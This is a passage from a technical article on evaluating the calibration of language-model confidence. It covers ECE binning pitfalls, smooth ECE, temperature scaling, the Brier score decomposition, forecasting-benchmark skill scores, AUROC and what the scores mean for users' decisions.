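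Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the number of equal-mass bins, which starts with a few and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. This "sweep" had less bias than the debiased estimate on realistic simulated models, but more on perfectly calibrated ones. The choice of estimator can also change which recalibration method is picked. When they used calibration error to pick the best of three methods for each of ten image classifiers, standard ECE led to the same pick as their most careful estimate for three classifiers, and the sweep did for seven. But the sweep assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which an evaluator should check before using it on a language model's stated confidence.

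Researchers use the bootstrap to estimate how much the result would vary with a different set of questions, which none of these methods shows. They draw a new sample of the same size from their own questions, allowing repeats, and recompute the score. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the scores as an interval. To compare two methods, they should use the same resampled questions for both and find the interval for the difference between their scores.

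*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports bootstrap intervals for the ECE of eight families of open language models, tested on multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. LLaMA3 had an ECE of 0.046 in English, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.088. Aya had an ECE of 0.268 in the other languages, with an interval from 0.267 to 0.291. Both intervals extend further above the estimate than below it because every resample adds chance variation to what was already in the data, which pushes ECE up again. A bootstrap interval therefore shows the uncertainty in an ECE but doesn't correct its bias, and researchers with small test sets should combine it with a debiased estimate or a simulated baseline.

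### The result depends on the bins

Wide bins make ECE too low when overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. Narrow bins make it too high because each contains few answers, so accuracy can differ from confidence by chance. The best number of bins depends on how much data there is and how the confidence scores are distributed.

Zhou and colleagues checked how much this mattered by recomputing their results with different numbers of equal-width bins:

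| Bins | LLaMA3, English | LLaMA3, other languages | Aya, English | Aya, other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.179 | 0.199 | 0.259 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.207 | 0.268 |
| 15 | 0.050 | 0.233 | 0.203 | 0.275 |
| 20 | 0.056 | 0.228 | 0.217 | 0.283 |
| 25 | 0.061 | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.283 |

The main conclusion, that these models are better calibrated in English, holds in every row. The figures for other languages are also fairly stable from ten bins upward. This is good evidence that the choice of bins need not invalidate a study meant to detect large differences.

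LLaMA3's English score, however, nearly doubles between 5 and 25 bins. A perfectly calibrated model that answered the same number of English questions, 1,000, with confidence spread evenly from 0.25 to 1 would have an ECE of about 0.03 with ten bins and 0.05 with 25 by chance alone. Most of LLaMA3's increase from ten bins to 25 could therefore be noise. The number of bins would be a much greater concern in comparing two models that both scored around 0.05 than it was for Zhou and colleagues.

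ECE can also jump when confidence scores barely change. Suppose assistant A's scores shift to 0.701 on its 140 right answers and 0.699 on its 60 wrong ones. With ten equal-width bins, the boundary at 0.7 now separates the right answers from the wrong ones. One bin has 70.1% confidence and 100% accuracy, and the other has 69.9% confidence and 0% accuracy. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.42. With 15 bins, no boundary falls between the two scores, and the ECE is 0.0004.

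Błasiok and Nakkiran built a less extreme example, with scores spread over the whole range. They raised the scores of right answers and lowered the scores of wrong answers by at most 0.05, and the ECE with 20 bins rose from 0.06 to 0.31.

It is slightly unfair to call the high ECE a mistake, because every answer at 0.701 in the altered version of A is right, which makes 0.701 far too low. But a reader who sees an ECE of 0.42 would not guess that changing all the confidence scores back to 0.7, a shift of at most 0.001, would make them perfectly calibrated.

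Stated confidence creates a more ordinary version of the problem, because round numbers often fall exactly on a bin boundary. Answers at 0.90 are grouped with those at 0.85 if each bin includes its upper limit, but with those at 0.95 if each bin includes its lower limit, so two programs can compute different ECEs from the same data. Giving each stated number its own bin avoids this.

For confidence that varies continuously, Błasiok and Nakkiran propose smooth ECE, which replaces the bins with a moving average. At every confidence level $t$, it averages the difference between correctness and confidence over all the answers, giving the most weight to answers with confidence near $t$:

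$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i) \right| dt$$

Here $c_i$ is an answer's confidence, $y_i$ is its correctness label, and $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, folded back at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside that range. A wider curve mixes more answers and gives a lower score. Błasiok and Nakkiran use the one width at which the score equals the width, so the user doesn't have to choose it.

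On the altered version of A, smooth ECE is about 0.02. For assistant C, it is 0.2, the same as ordinary ECE, because C's errors all go in one direction and smoothing can't cancel them. In the earlier example with scores of 0.81 and 0.89, smooth ECE is about 0.05, which is closer to the true 0.08 than the binned ECE of 0 but still too low.

Smooth ECE also has guaranteed bounds, which ordinary ECE lacks, based on the smallest average change in the confidence scores that would make them perfectly calibrated. It is always at least half that change and at most twice its square root. It is still an estimate from a sample, so it needs an interval too. A report should also identify which measure it used, since *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists another "smooth ECE" with a fixed width of 0.01.

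Devic and colleagues recommend smooth ECE for test sets of fewer than 5,000 questions. Of the 40 papers they reviewed, 16 used ECE, many of them on test sets below that size, and only one used smooth ECE. In that paper, some of the methods ranked differently under the two measures.

But in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary ECE with their own smoothed version on trained image classifiers and found that the two stayed close. Sudden jumps in ECE may therefore be rare outside examples built to produce them. That fits the results of Zhou and colleagues, who were also measuring large differences on plenty of data. The case for smooth ECE is strongest when the test set is small and the methods have similar scores, as in many comparisons of confidence methods for language models.

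### Other answers and other groups

The ECE in these examples covers only the answer the model chose. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a system reports a 50% chance of a benign tumor, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. ECE would include only the 50%, but the patient may care more about the 10%.

For the tenant from earlier, a model might similarly put 60% on the lease allowing subletting, 35% on it requiring the landlord's consent and 5% on it forbidding subletting. If subletting would lead to eviction under the last reading, the tenant needs the 5% to be accurate, and a low ECE for chosen answers doesn't show that it is. The remedy is to compute calibration error separately for each possible answer and then average the results, with more weight on the answers that matter most. This works for multiple-choice questions and diagnoses but is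 much harder for open-ended replies, where nobody has a complete list of the possible answers.

An overall ECE can also hide differences between groups of questions or users. LLaMA3 had an ECE of 0.046 in English but 0.309 on the same kind of questions in Korean, so a test only in English would miss the larger error. Pooling groups can even make miscalibration disappear from the overall score, as in the earlier example of geography and legal questions.

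The remedy is to report ECE for each group that matters, but a group of 100 answers will usually have a higher ECE than a group of 1,000 with the same true calibration. The model will therefore tend to look worse calibrated for minority groups even where it isn't. Simulating a perfectly calibrated model using each group's own confidence scores shows how much of the difference chance could explain.

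### Temperature scaling

The most common way to lower a model's ECE is temperature scaling. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each option, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for option $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal and lowers the model's confidence in its chosen answer. A temperature below 1 does the reverse. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the best temperature is usually above 1, because neural networks are often overconfident.

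Developers choose $T$ using labeled questions outside the test set. Zhou and colleagues, for example, tried 60 temperatures between 0.05 and 5, then searched more finely around the best one. They judged each temperature by the average logarithm of the model's probabilities for the correct options. Guo and colleagues, who popularized the method, found it the simplest and fastest of the methods they tested, and often the most effective.

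For a question with two options, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a confidence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. Every confidence score goes through the same formula, and their order stays the same. AUROC depends only on that order, so it can't change.

Suppose assistant C had given a confidence of 0.99 instead of 1.0, on questions with two options, since no temperature can change a confidence of exactly 1. A temperature of 2 would turn its scores of 0.99 and 0.8 into about 0.91 and 0.67. Its ECE would fall from about 0.2 to 0.09, and its AUROC would stay at 0.74.

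A more flexible method, histogram binning, replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score. It would change C's two scores to 0.9 and 0.5, which turns C into B and brings its ECE to 0. The new scores would separate right answers from wrong ones no better than the old scores did. Replacing both scores with 0.7 would also bring the ECE to 0, but it would turn C into A and remove the information C's scores gave about which answers were more likely to be right. A developer can't choose between these two repairs using ECE alone.

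Temperature scaling never changes which option the model chooses, so accuracy stays the same. With more than two options, it can change how questions rank by confidence, because the rescaled confidence depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to its chosen answer and 0.40 to one rival on one question, and 0.58 to its chosen answer and 0.14 to each of three rivals on another. A temperature of 0.5 changes the confidence scores to 0.69 and 0.85, reversing their order.

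In practice, such reversals seem to have little effect on AUROC. When Zhou and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, ECE fell slightly, from 0.235 to 0.226, and AUROC stayed at 0.652. When they applied it to confidence scores averaged over several of the model's internal layers, ECE rose from 0.139 to 0.150. ECE can rise because they chose the temperature to give the correct options high probability, which usually lowers ECE but doesn't have to.

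Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence with a single number, so it can only correct errors that follow a simple pattern. Park and colleagues found it inadequate for process reward models, which estimate whether a partly finished chain of reasoning will reach the right answer. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which temperature scaling did better than a related method when researchers checked only the answers the model chose, but worse when they checked every possible answer.

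The correction may also fail on questions unlike those used to choose it. LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English and underconfident in the other languages, so a temperature chosen on English questions would be close to 1 and leave the other languages almost uncorrected. Devic and colleagues found that of the 19 methods in their review that learn a correction from labeled data, only 10 had been tested on a kind of data they hadn't learned from.

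## Computing the Brier score and separating its parts

The Brier score needs no bins. For each answer, the evaluator takes the difference between the confidence score and the correctness label, squares it, and then averages the squares over all $N$ answers:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

As before, $c_i$ is an answer's confidence score and $y_i$ is its correctness label. At 80% confidence, a right answer scores 0.04 and a wrong one scores 0.64. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A model that gives every answer 50% confidence scores 0.25, regardless of how many answers are correct.

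Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for every possible outcome, however many there are, so it runs from 0 to 2. With two outcomes it is exactly twice the modern score, so the constant 30% rain forecast that scored 0.42 in Brier's paper would score 0.21 today. If a model gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three options in a multiple-choice question and the first is right, the two-outcome version uses only the 0.6 and gives 0.16, while the original uses all three numbers and gives 0.26.

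Assistants A, B and C, who each got 140 of the same 200 questions right, have Brier scores of 0.21, 0.17 and 0.22. For B, the 90 right answers at 0.9 confidence add 0.01 each, the 10 wrong ones at 0.9 add 0.81 each, and the 100 answers at 0.5 add 0.25 each. The total is 34, or 0.17 per answer. A and B both have a perfect ECE of 0, but B has the better Brier score.

### Why stating the true probability is best

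Suppose an answer has a probability $q$ of being right and the model states $p$. With probability $q$ the cost is $(1-p)^2$, and otherwise it is $p^2$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last part, $q(1-q)$, doesn't depend on $p$, the probability the model outputs. The part before it is 0 when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when, and only when, the model outputs the true probability. This makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule.

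By this formula, a forecast that misses the true probability by $\varepsilon$ raises the expected Brier score by $\varepsilon^2$, whatever the true probability is (Hoessly, 2025, *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*). An error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01.

Without the squaring, the Brier score would not be proper. If the score were the plain distance between $p$ and the label, its expected value would be $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$. This is linear in $p$, so a model with a 70% chance of being right would get its lowest expected score at a confidence of 100%. ECE isn't proper either, since replacing all of B's confidence scores with 0.7 would make it identical to A and leave its ECE at 0.

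Propriety doesn't guarantee that the Brier score ranks two imperfect forecasts as a user would. Hoessly discusses an event with a 10% chance. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.100 and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125, so the 0% forecast scores better. But a person who hears that the event can't happen may be much worse off than one who hears 25%.

### Murphy's three terms

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three terms. Put all the answers with the same confidence in one group. Group $k$ has $n_k$ answers with confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$. The algebra from the proof, with $a_k$ in place of $q$, gives the average score within the group:

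$$(c_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$$

The second part is the variance of the correctness labels within the group. If $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy, the variance of all the labels together is $\bar a(1-\bar a)$. This total equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between them, so the part within groups is the total minus the part between. Averaging over the groups therefore gives

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration term}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution term}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

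The calibration term uses the same gaps as ECE, but squared. The resolution term measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. Because the formula subtracts this term, higher resolution improves the score. The uncertainty term is the Brier score of a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Assistant | Calibration term | Resolution term | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
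| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.2 |

B beats A because of its resolution, which ECE ignores. C has the same resolution, but its miscalibration raises its score by more than its resolution lowers it, so it scores slightly worse than A. Someone who takes the confidences at face value might be better off with A. A developer would probably prefer C, because recalibration could lower its score to 0.17 but would not help A.

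Zhou and colleagues applied a similar correction, temperature scaling, to Aya, the model that was overconfident in every language. Its Brier score on a multilingual exam fell from 0.305 to 0.238. Accuracy stayed at 49% and AUROC at 0.683, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from the calibration term.

### A better score with worse calibration

Because the Brier score adds the three terms together, a more accurate model can get a better (lower) score even if it is worse calibrated. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and always says 70%, while another is right 95% of the time and always says 80%. The first model is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21, while the second scores 0.07 despite being underconfident by 15 percentage points.

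Researchers nonetheless often treat a low Brier score as evidence of good calibration. *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) does this in a study of medical exam questions. Its scores range from 0.07 for GPT-5.1, which got 89% of the questions right, to 0.28 for the small model Qwen3-4B, which got 57% right. The uncertainty terms for those accuracies are 0.10 and 0.25, so the difference between them accounts for about 0.15 of the 0.21 difference in Brier score.

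The main experiment has the same problem. Testoni and Calixto added a sentence to each question saying that the patient identifies as homosexual. The accuracy of one medical model, OpenBioLLM-70B, fell from 77.4% to 70.2%, and its Brier score rose by 32%, from about 0.10 to 0.13. Testoni and Calixto interpret this rise as a sharp decline in calibration. But the fall in accuracy raises the uncertainty term from 0.175 to 0.209, an increase as large as the whole rise in the score. The model's average confidence also fell, from 74.9% to 69.4%, which brought it closer to the model's accuracy. The drop in accuracy is a serious finding. Calibration may also have worsened at particular levels of confidence, but the rise in the Brier score isn't evidence that it did.

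Low accuracy can also give a model a good Brier score, because the uncertainty term is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks as accuracy moves toward 0% or 100%. A model that is right 10% of the time and always assigns 10% confidence scores 0.09, much better than B.

This explains an odd result in the study by Zhou and colleagues. LLaMA3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, 0.419, but its Brier score of 0.196 was its second best outside English. Its accuracy in Chinese was 23%, slightly below what guessing among four options would give, and its AUROC was 0.506, so its confidence scores were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score looks good only because low confidence in answers that are usually wrong incurs a small penalty. A constant confidence of 23% would have scored better, at 0.178.

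But the ECE in this comparison is probably wrong. An ECE can't be larger than the average distance between confidence and the correctness label. LLaMA3's average confidence in Chinese was 22.2% on right answers and 23.6% on wrong ones, so that distance was 0.36. Perhaps the calculation gave every bin equal weight, so that a handful of answers in a nearly empty bin counted as much as hundreds in a full one. Mistral, another model in the study, has an ECE of 0.398 and a Brier score of 0.062 in Hindi. That is also impossible, because a Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE, which here is 0.158.

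This casts doubt on the study's other ECEs outside English, including the 0.309 for Korean. Its main finding may still hold, since LLaMA3's average accuracy and average confidence differ by 2.5 points in English and by an average of 6.7 points in the other languages. Any evaluator who computes both scores could compare the Brier score with the squared ECE in a few seconds.

### Scores from different question sets

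A forecaster who knows every true probability still gets a Brier score above 0 unless every outcome is certain, and the size of that score depends on the questions. Hoessly simulated patients with known risks. Predictions that matched each patient's true probability of smoking had a median score of 0.168. Predictions of osteoporosis that were 10 percentage points too high for everyone had a better median score, 0.064, because osteoporosis is rare and most cases are therefore easy to predict.

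This problem remains even when populations have the same overall event frequency. In two of Hoessly's simulated populations, the event happened half the time. Perfect predictions scored 0.200 in the population where most risks were near 50%, while predictions with random errors of up to 20 percentage points scored 0.179 in the population where risks were spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, show how this affects a real comparison. They gave six models questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, without any search or background. In this kind of test the probability refers to the event, not to the model's own answer, so the uncertainty term depends only on how often the events happened. The researchers split the score of the Claude Opus models into its parts for two sets of questions:

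| | Settled by the end of 2024 | Settled after mid-2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration term | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution term | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The Brier score improved by 0.014 on the later questions, although the forecasts were worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Calibration improved, but the uncertainty term, which depends only on the questions, fell by 0.018, more than the whole improvement in the score.

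Scores for the same model can differ by much more than this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.189 on the later Polymarket questions, while *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports 0.273 for it on 208 questions from another prediction market.

The remedy is to compare models on the same questions, as Li and colleagues also did. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1, with a bootstrap interval from 0.001 to 0.017. A difference this small would be easy to miss in two separate scores.

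### Bins again

Murphy's formula is exact when every answer in a group has the same confidence. With continuous scores, the evaluator has to use bins, and the calibration and resolution terms then have the same faults as a binned ECE. In the earlier example where 0.81 and 0.89 shared a bin and their errors canceled, both terms are 0 and uncertainty is 0.1275, so the formula gives 0.1275, but the actual Brier score is 0.1323. A mismatch like this is a sign that the bins are too wide.

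Small bins inflate both the calibration term and the resolution term. In the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated model with 200 answers in ten bins, both terms should be 0, but chance alone makes each about 0.01. These errors nearly cancel in the Brier score, so apart from ordinary random variation, the score is more trustworthy on a small sample than its parts are.

### Rare but confident errors

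The Brier penalty for a single answer is at most 1. A wrong answer scores 0.980 at 99% confidence and 0.9998 at 99.99%, so claiming near certainty adds almost no extra penalty. Suppose a tenant who sublets has a 1% chance of eviction, and the model puts it at 0.01%, a hundred times too low. Compared with the correct estimate, this raises the expected score by about 0.0001. An estimate of 10% would raise it by 0.0081, about 80 times as much.

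The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%, and it has no upper limit. On this score, a forecast of 10% is only about twice as bad as one of 0.01% in the eviction example.

The logarithmic score has no upper limit, which is a problem for language models because they often assign 100% confidence to their answers. C assigned 100% to ten wrong answers, so its logarithmic score is infinite, and a single such answer would have been enough to make it so. Evaluators can cap confidence at, say, 99.9%, but then the result depends on the cap. The Brier score is easier to use and can also be interpreted as an average loss over many possible decisions. However, it is a poor guide when the danger comes from rare events to which a model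 assigns zero probability.

### Skill scores and recent forecasting results

A Brier score of 0.19 means little until one knows what an uninformed forecaster would have got. The Brier skill score makes that comparison:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\text{BS}_\text{ref}}$$

The skill score usually compares a forecaster with one who gives the overall frequency every time and whose Brier score therefore equals the uncertainty term. The skill score is then the resolution term minus the calibration term, all divided by the uncertainty term. It is 0 for A, 0.19 for B and −0.05 for C. By this measure, LLaMA3's Chinese results drop from second best outside English to second worst.

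*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) uses the skill score in KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that were settled after the models' training data ended. The answer was yes for 40% of the questions, so the reference score was 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 scored better than the reference, and Nel concludes that most models' probabilities were worse than uninformed guessing.

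The published tables suggest another explanation. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then the probability of yes, so a model that answered no should have given a probability below 50%.

| Model | Brier score | Skill score | Times it answered no | Times it gave yes less than 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 0.057 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | −0.407 | 204 | 42 |
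| Qwen3-235B | 0.346 | −0.437 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.347 | −0.446 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 0.433 | −0.799 | 231 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 answered no 231 times but almost never gave yes a probability below 50%. It was apparently stating its confidence in its own answer, so the scoring treated "95% sure it's no" as a 95% chance of yes. Three other models seem to have done this some of the time. Only Claude mostly followed the instruction to report the probability of yes, and it had the only positive skill score. The models may well have been overconfident too, since GPT-5.2's average stated confidence was 80% and its accuracy was 65%, but the large negative skill scores probably result from a misunderstanding about which number to report.

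Claude's published bins give a calibration term of 0.020, a resolution term of 0.034 and an uncertainty term of 0.241. Its skill score was 0.057, and perfect recalibration would have raised it to about 0.14. Its Brier score was better than the reference by only 0.014, which could be due to chance on 300 questions.

The larger test by Li and colleagues provides firmer evidence for models of about the same age. On the later questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the reference, giving skill scores of roughly 0.11 to 0.15. The small Qwen2.5-7B did worse than the reference.

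Those models were given only the question. Systems that can search for information and combine several models do far better. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several such systems were statistically indistinguishable in mid-2026 from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. ForecastBench, the institute's continuously updated test, reports a "Brier Index" adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. According to Epoch AI, a research group, perfect forecasts score 100% on this scale and an uninformed guess scores 50%.

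This comparison depends heavily on the adjustment. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the AI systems answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also says that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

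A competition from the summer of 2026 avoids the problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The points come from a head-to-head scoring system and don't convert to Brier scores, but the results support the view that the best systems now forecast about as well as skilled people.

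Skill also depends on the reference. A market price is harder to beat than the overall frequency because it already contains many people's information. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that uses the market price as its reference, estimates that even a good forecaster's advantage over a busy market would be only 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier scale. *The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and that none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests.

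### What AUROC adds

AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. B's 140 right and 60 wrong answers make 8,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence (0.9 against 0.5) in 4,500 of them, the two are tied in 3,400, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 500. The AUROC is (4,500 + 3,400 / 2) / 8,400, or 0.74.

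C has the same AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It can therefore detect useful information in badly scaled confidence. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.273, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. But its AUROC, here comparing events that happened with events that didn't, was 0.677, so its forecasts did contain information, and recalibration might have made them useful.

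The resolution term also measures discrimination, but unlike AUROC it can't exceed the uncertainty term. A model with 95% accuracy can therefore have a resolution of at most 0.0475, even if its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, while AUROC has no such limit. Resolution also ignores whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. In the example where 89% of answers at 0.81 were right and 81% of those at 0.89, putting the two confidence levels in separate groups gives a resolution of 0.0016, which is positive because accuracy differs between them. The AUROC is 0.42, below the 0.5 of an uninformative score, which shows that higher confidence goes with lower accuracy.

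AUROC has other weaknesses besides ignoring miscalibration. It is unstable when a model makes few mistakes. If 10 of 200 answers are wrong, for example, the whole result depends on those 10. A test that mixes very easy and very hard questions can also produce a high AUROC even if the model can't tell which of its answers to the hard questions are right.

### What to print beside the score

Evaluators should therefore report a Brier score with the model's accuracy, the calibration and resolution terms, and AUROC. Accuracy determines the uncertainty term when the confidence is in the model's own answers. For forecasts of events, evaluators should instead report the share of events that happened. They should also explain how they grouped the answers to compute the calibration and resolution terms. Calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty should come close to the reported Brier score.

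For C, the entry would be a Brier score of 0.22, accuracy of 70%, a calibration term of 0.05, a resolution term of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.74. A developer who saw only the 0.22 might discard C in favor of A. The other figures show that C's confidence tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and that recalibrating it could lower the score by up to 0.05.

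## Working out what a score means for a person's decisions

C has the worst Brier score and worst ECE of the three imaginary assistants, but a user cares more about how many decisions they get right with its help. In the simplest case to work out, the user sees an answer and its confidence score, then either accepts the answer or decides alone.

### Accept the answer or decide alone

Suppose a user working alone gets 60% of questions right on every kind of question, including those where the assistant is unsure. This ignores anything the user knows about a particular question that the assistant doesn't. To be right as often as possible, the user should accept an answer if its chance of being right is above a threshold of 60%, and otherwise decide alone.

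A gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, so the user accepts all 200 and gets 140 right, or 70%. With B, the user accepts the 100 answers at 0.9 and gets 90 right. The user decides alone on the 100 at 0.5 and gets 60 right, for a total of 150, or 75%.

C's two confidence levels, 1.0 and 0.8, are both above the threshold. A user who takes them at face value accepts every answer and gets 70%, the same as with A. A user who has learned from experience that C's answers at 0.8 are right half the time will decide alone on those questions and get 75%, the same as with B. Either way, the user does at least as well with C as with A, although A has the better Brier score and a perfect ECE.

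Users with other levels of skill get different results:

| User's accuracy alone | With A | With C, taken at face value | With B, or with C once the user knows its scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 70% | 82.5% |
| 85% | 85% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 92.5% | 95% |

The user at 75% would do better with no assistant than by trusting C's stated confidence, because this user accepts the answers C gives at 0.8, and only half of those are correct. The user at 85% loses nothing by trusting it, even though C's errors are the same size, because this user rejects those answers anyway. Miscalibration changes a decision only if the user's threshold lies between the stated confidence and the real accuracy.

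Thresholds also depend on how bad each mistake would be. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Being caught in the rain without one is 3 units worse for her than having it, and carrying it on a dry day is 2 units worse than leaving it at home. She should carry it if the chance of rain is above 2/(2 + 3), or 40%.

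The same rule applies to accepting answers. The threshold is the harm from accepting a wrong answer divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from rejecting a right one. Suppose a model tells a tenant that the lease allows subletting. If wrongly accepting that answer would be 19 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, the tenant should sublet only if the answer has at least a 95% chance of being right.

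### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

The Brier score has an exact meaning in this model. A user with threshold $t$ has a chance $t$ of being right on their own. Accepting a wrong answer lowers their chance of being right by $t$, from $t$ to 0. Rejecting a right answer lowers it by $1-t$, from 1 to $t$.

Now suppose an answer has confidence $c$, and average the loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving each the same weight. If the answer is right, only users with thresholds above $c$ lose anything. If it is wrong, only users with thresholds below $c$ do:

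$$\text{right: } \int_c^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-c)^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } \int_0^c t\,dt = \frac{c^2}{2}$$

Doubling these gives $(1-c)^2$ and $c^2$, the Brier scores of a right and a wrong answer. For users who treat the confidence as the probability that the answer is right, the Brier score is therefore twice the average loss over all thresholds.

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) presents a method that covers both proper scoring rules and simple decisions between two options. Different proper scoring rules correspond to different weights on the decision thresholds. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) trace the underlying integral to 1966 in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They state the Brier result without the factor of 2, which doesn't affect how models rank.

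It is easy to turn this into team accuracy. If a user with threshold $t$ always made the better choice, they would be right on every question the assistant gets right and on a share $t$ of the rest. If the assistant's accuracy is $a$, that comes to $a + (1-a)t$. Subtracting the loss and averaging over all thresholds gives

$$\text{average team accuracy} = \frac{1 + a - \text{BS}}{2}$$

This is 74.5% for A, 76.5% for B and 74% for C. A's lead of 0.01 over C on the Brier score therefore corresponds to half a percentage point for an imaginary population whose skill is spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

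For the earlier model that was right 10% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.09, the formula gives an average team accuracy of 50.5%, while the same population would get 50% with no assistant.

### Why one user may rank models differently

Each user has only one threshold, and A's lead over C comes from users with thresholds between 70% and 80%, for whom A is better by up to 10 points. The two assistants are equally useful below 70%. C is better between 80% and 90%, and A is better above 90%, by amounts that cancel out. If a developer's users are all about 60% accurate, choosing A over C would not help them.

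This can happen even when both models are well calibrated. A fourth assistant, D, also gets 140 of the 200 questions right. It gives 100% confidence to 67 answers, all of them right, and 55% to the other 133, of which 73 are right.

| | B | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.001 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.165 |
| Team accuracy, user at 60% | 75% | 73.4% |
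| Team accuracy, user at 90% | 90% | 93.4% |

D has a better Brier score than B and almost the same scores otherwise, but a user who is right 60% of the time on their own is better off with B. That user gains most from a large group of answers they can safely accept, even if a few are wrong. A user who is already right 90% of the time gains nothing from accepting answers that are 90% reliable, but does gain from a smaller group that is always right.

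*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) makes the same objection to the Brier score, which gives thresholds of 5% and 90% the same weight even for someone who uses only one of them. This seems especially wasteful for two-choice questions. Anyone can get 50% by guessing, so if the only aim is to be right, half of the score's weight falls on thresholds below 50%, which no sensible user would have.

Medical statisticians have made a similar complaint. When doctors decide whether to order a biopsy, for example, the relevant thresholds may run only from 5% to 20%. Flores and colleagues therefore average the loss over a chosen range instead of over all thresholds. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) similarly gives more weight to the thresholds that are more likely to apply. For users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 55% and 65%, A and C tie at 70%, D averages 73.4% and B averages 75%. To do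 this, an evaluator needs only a rough idea of the range of users' thresholds.

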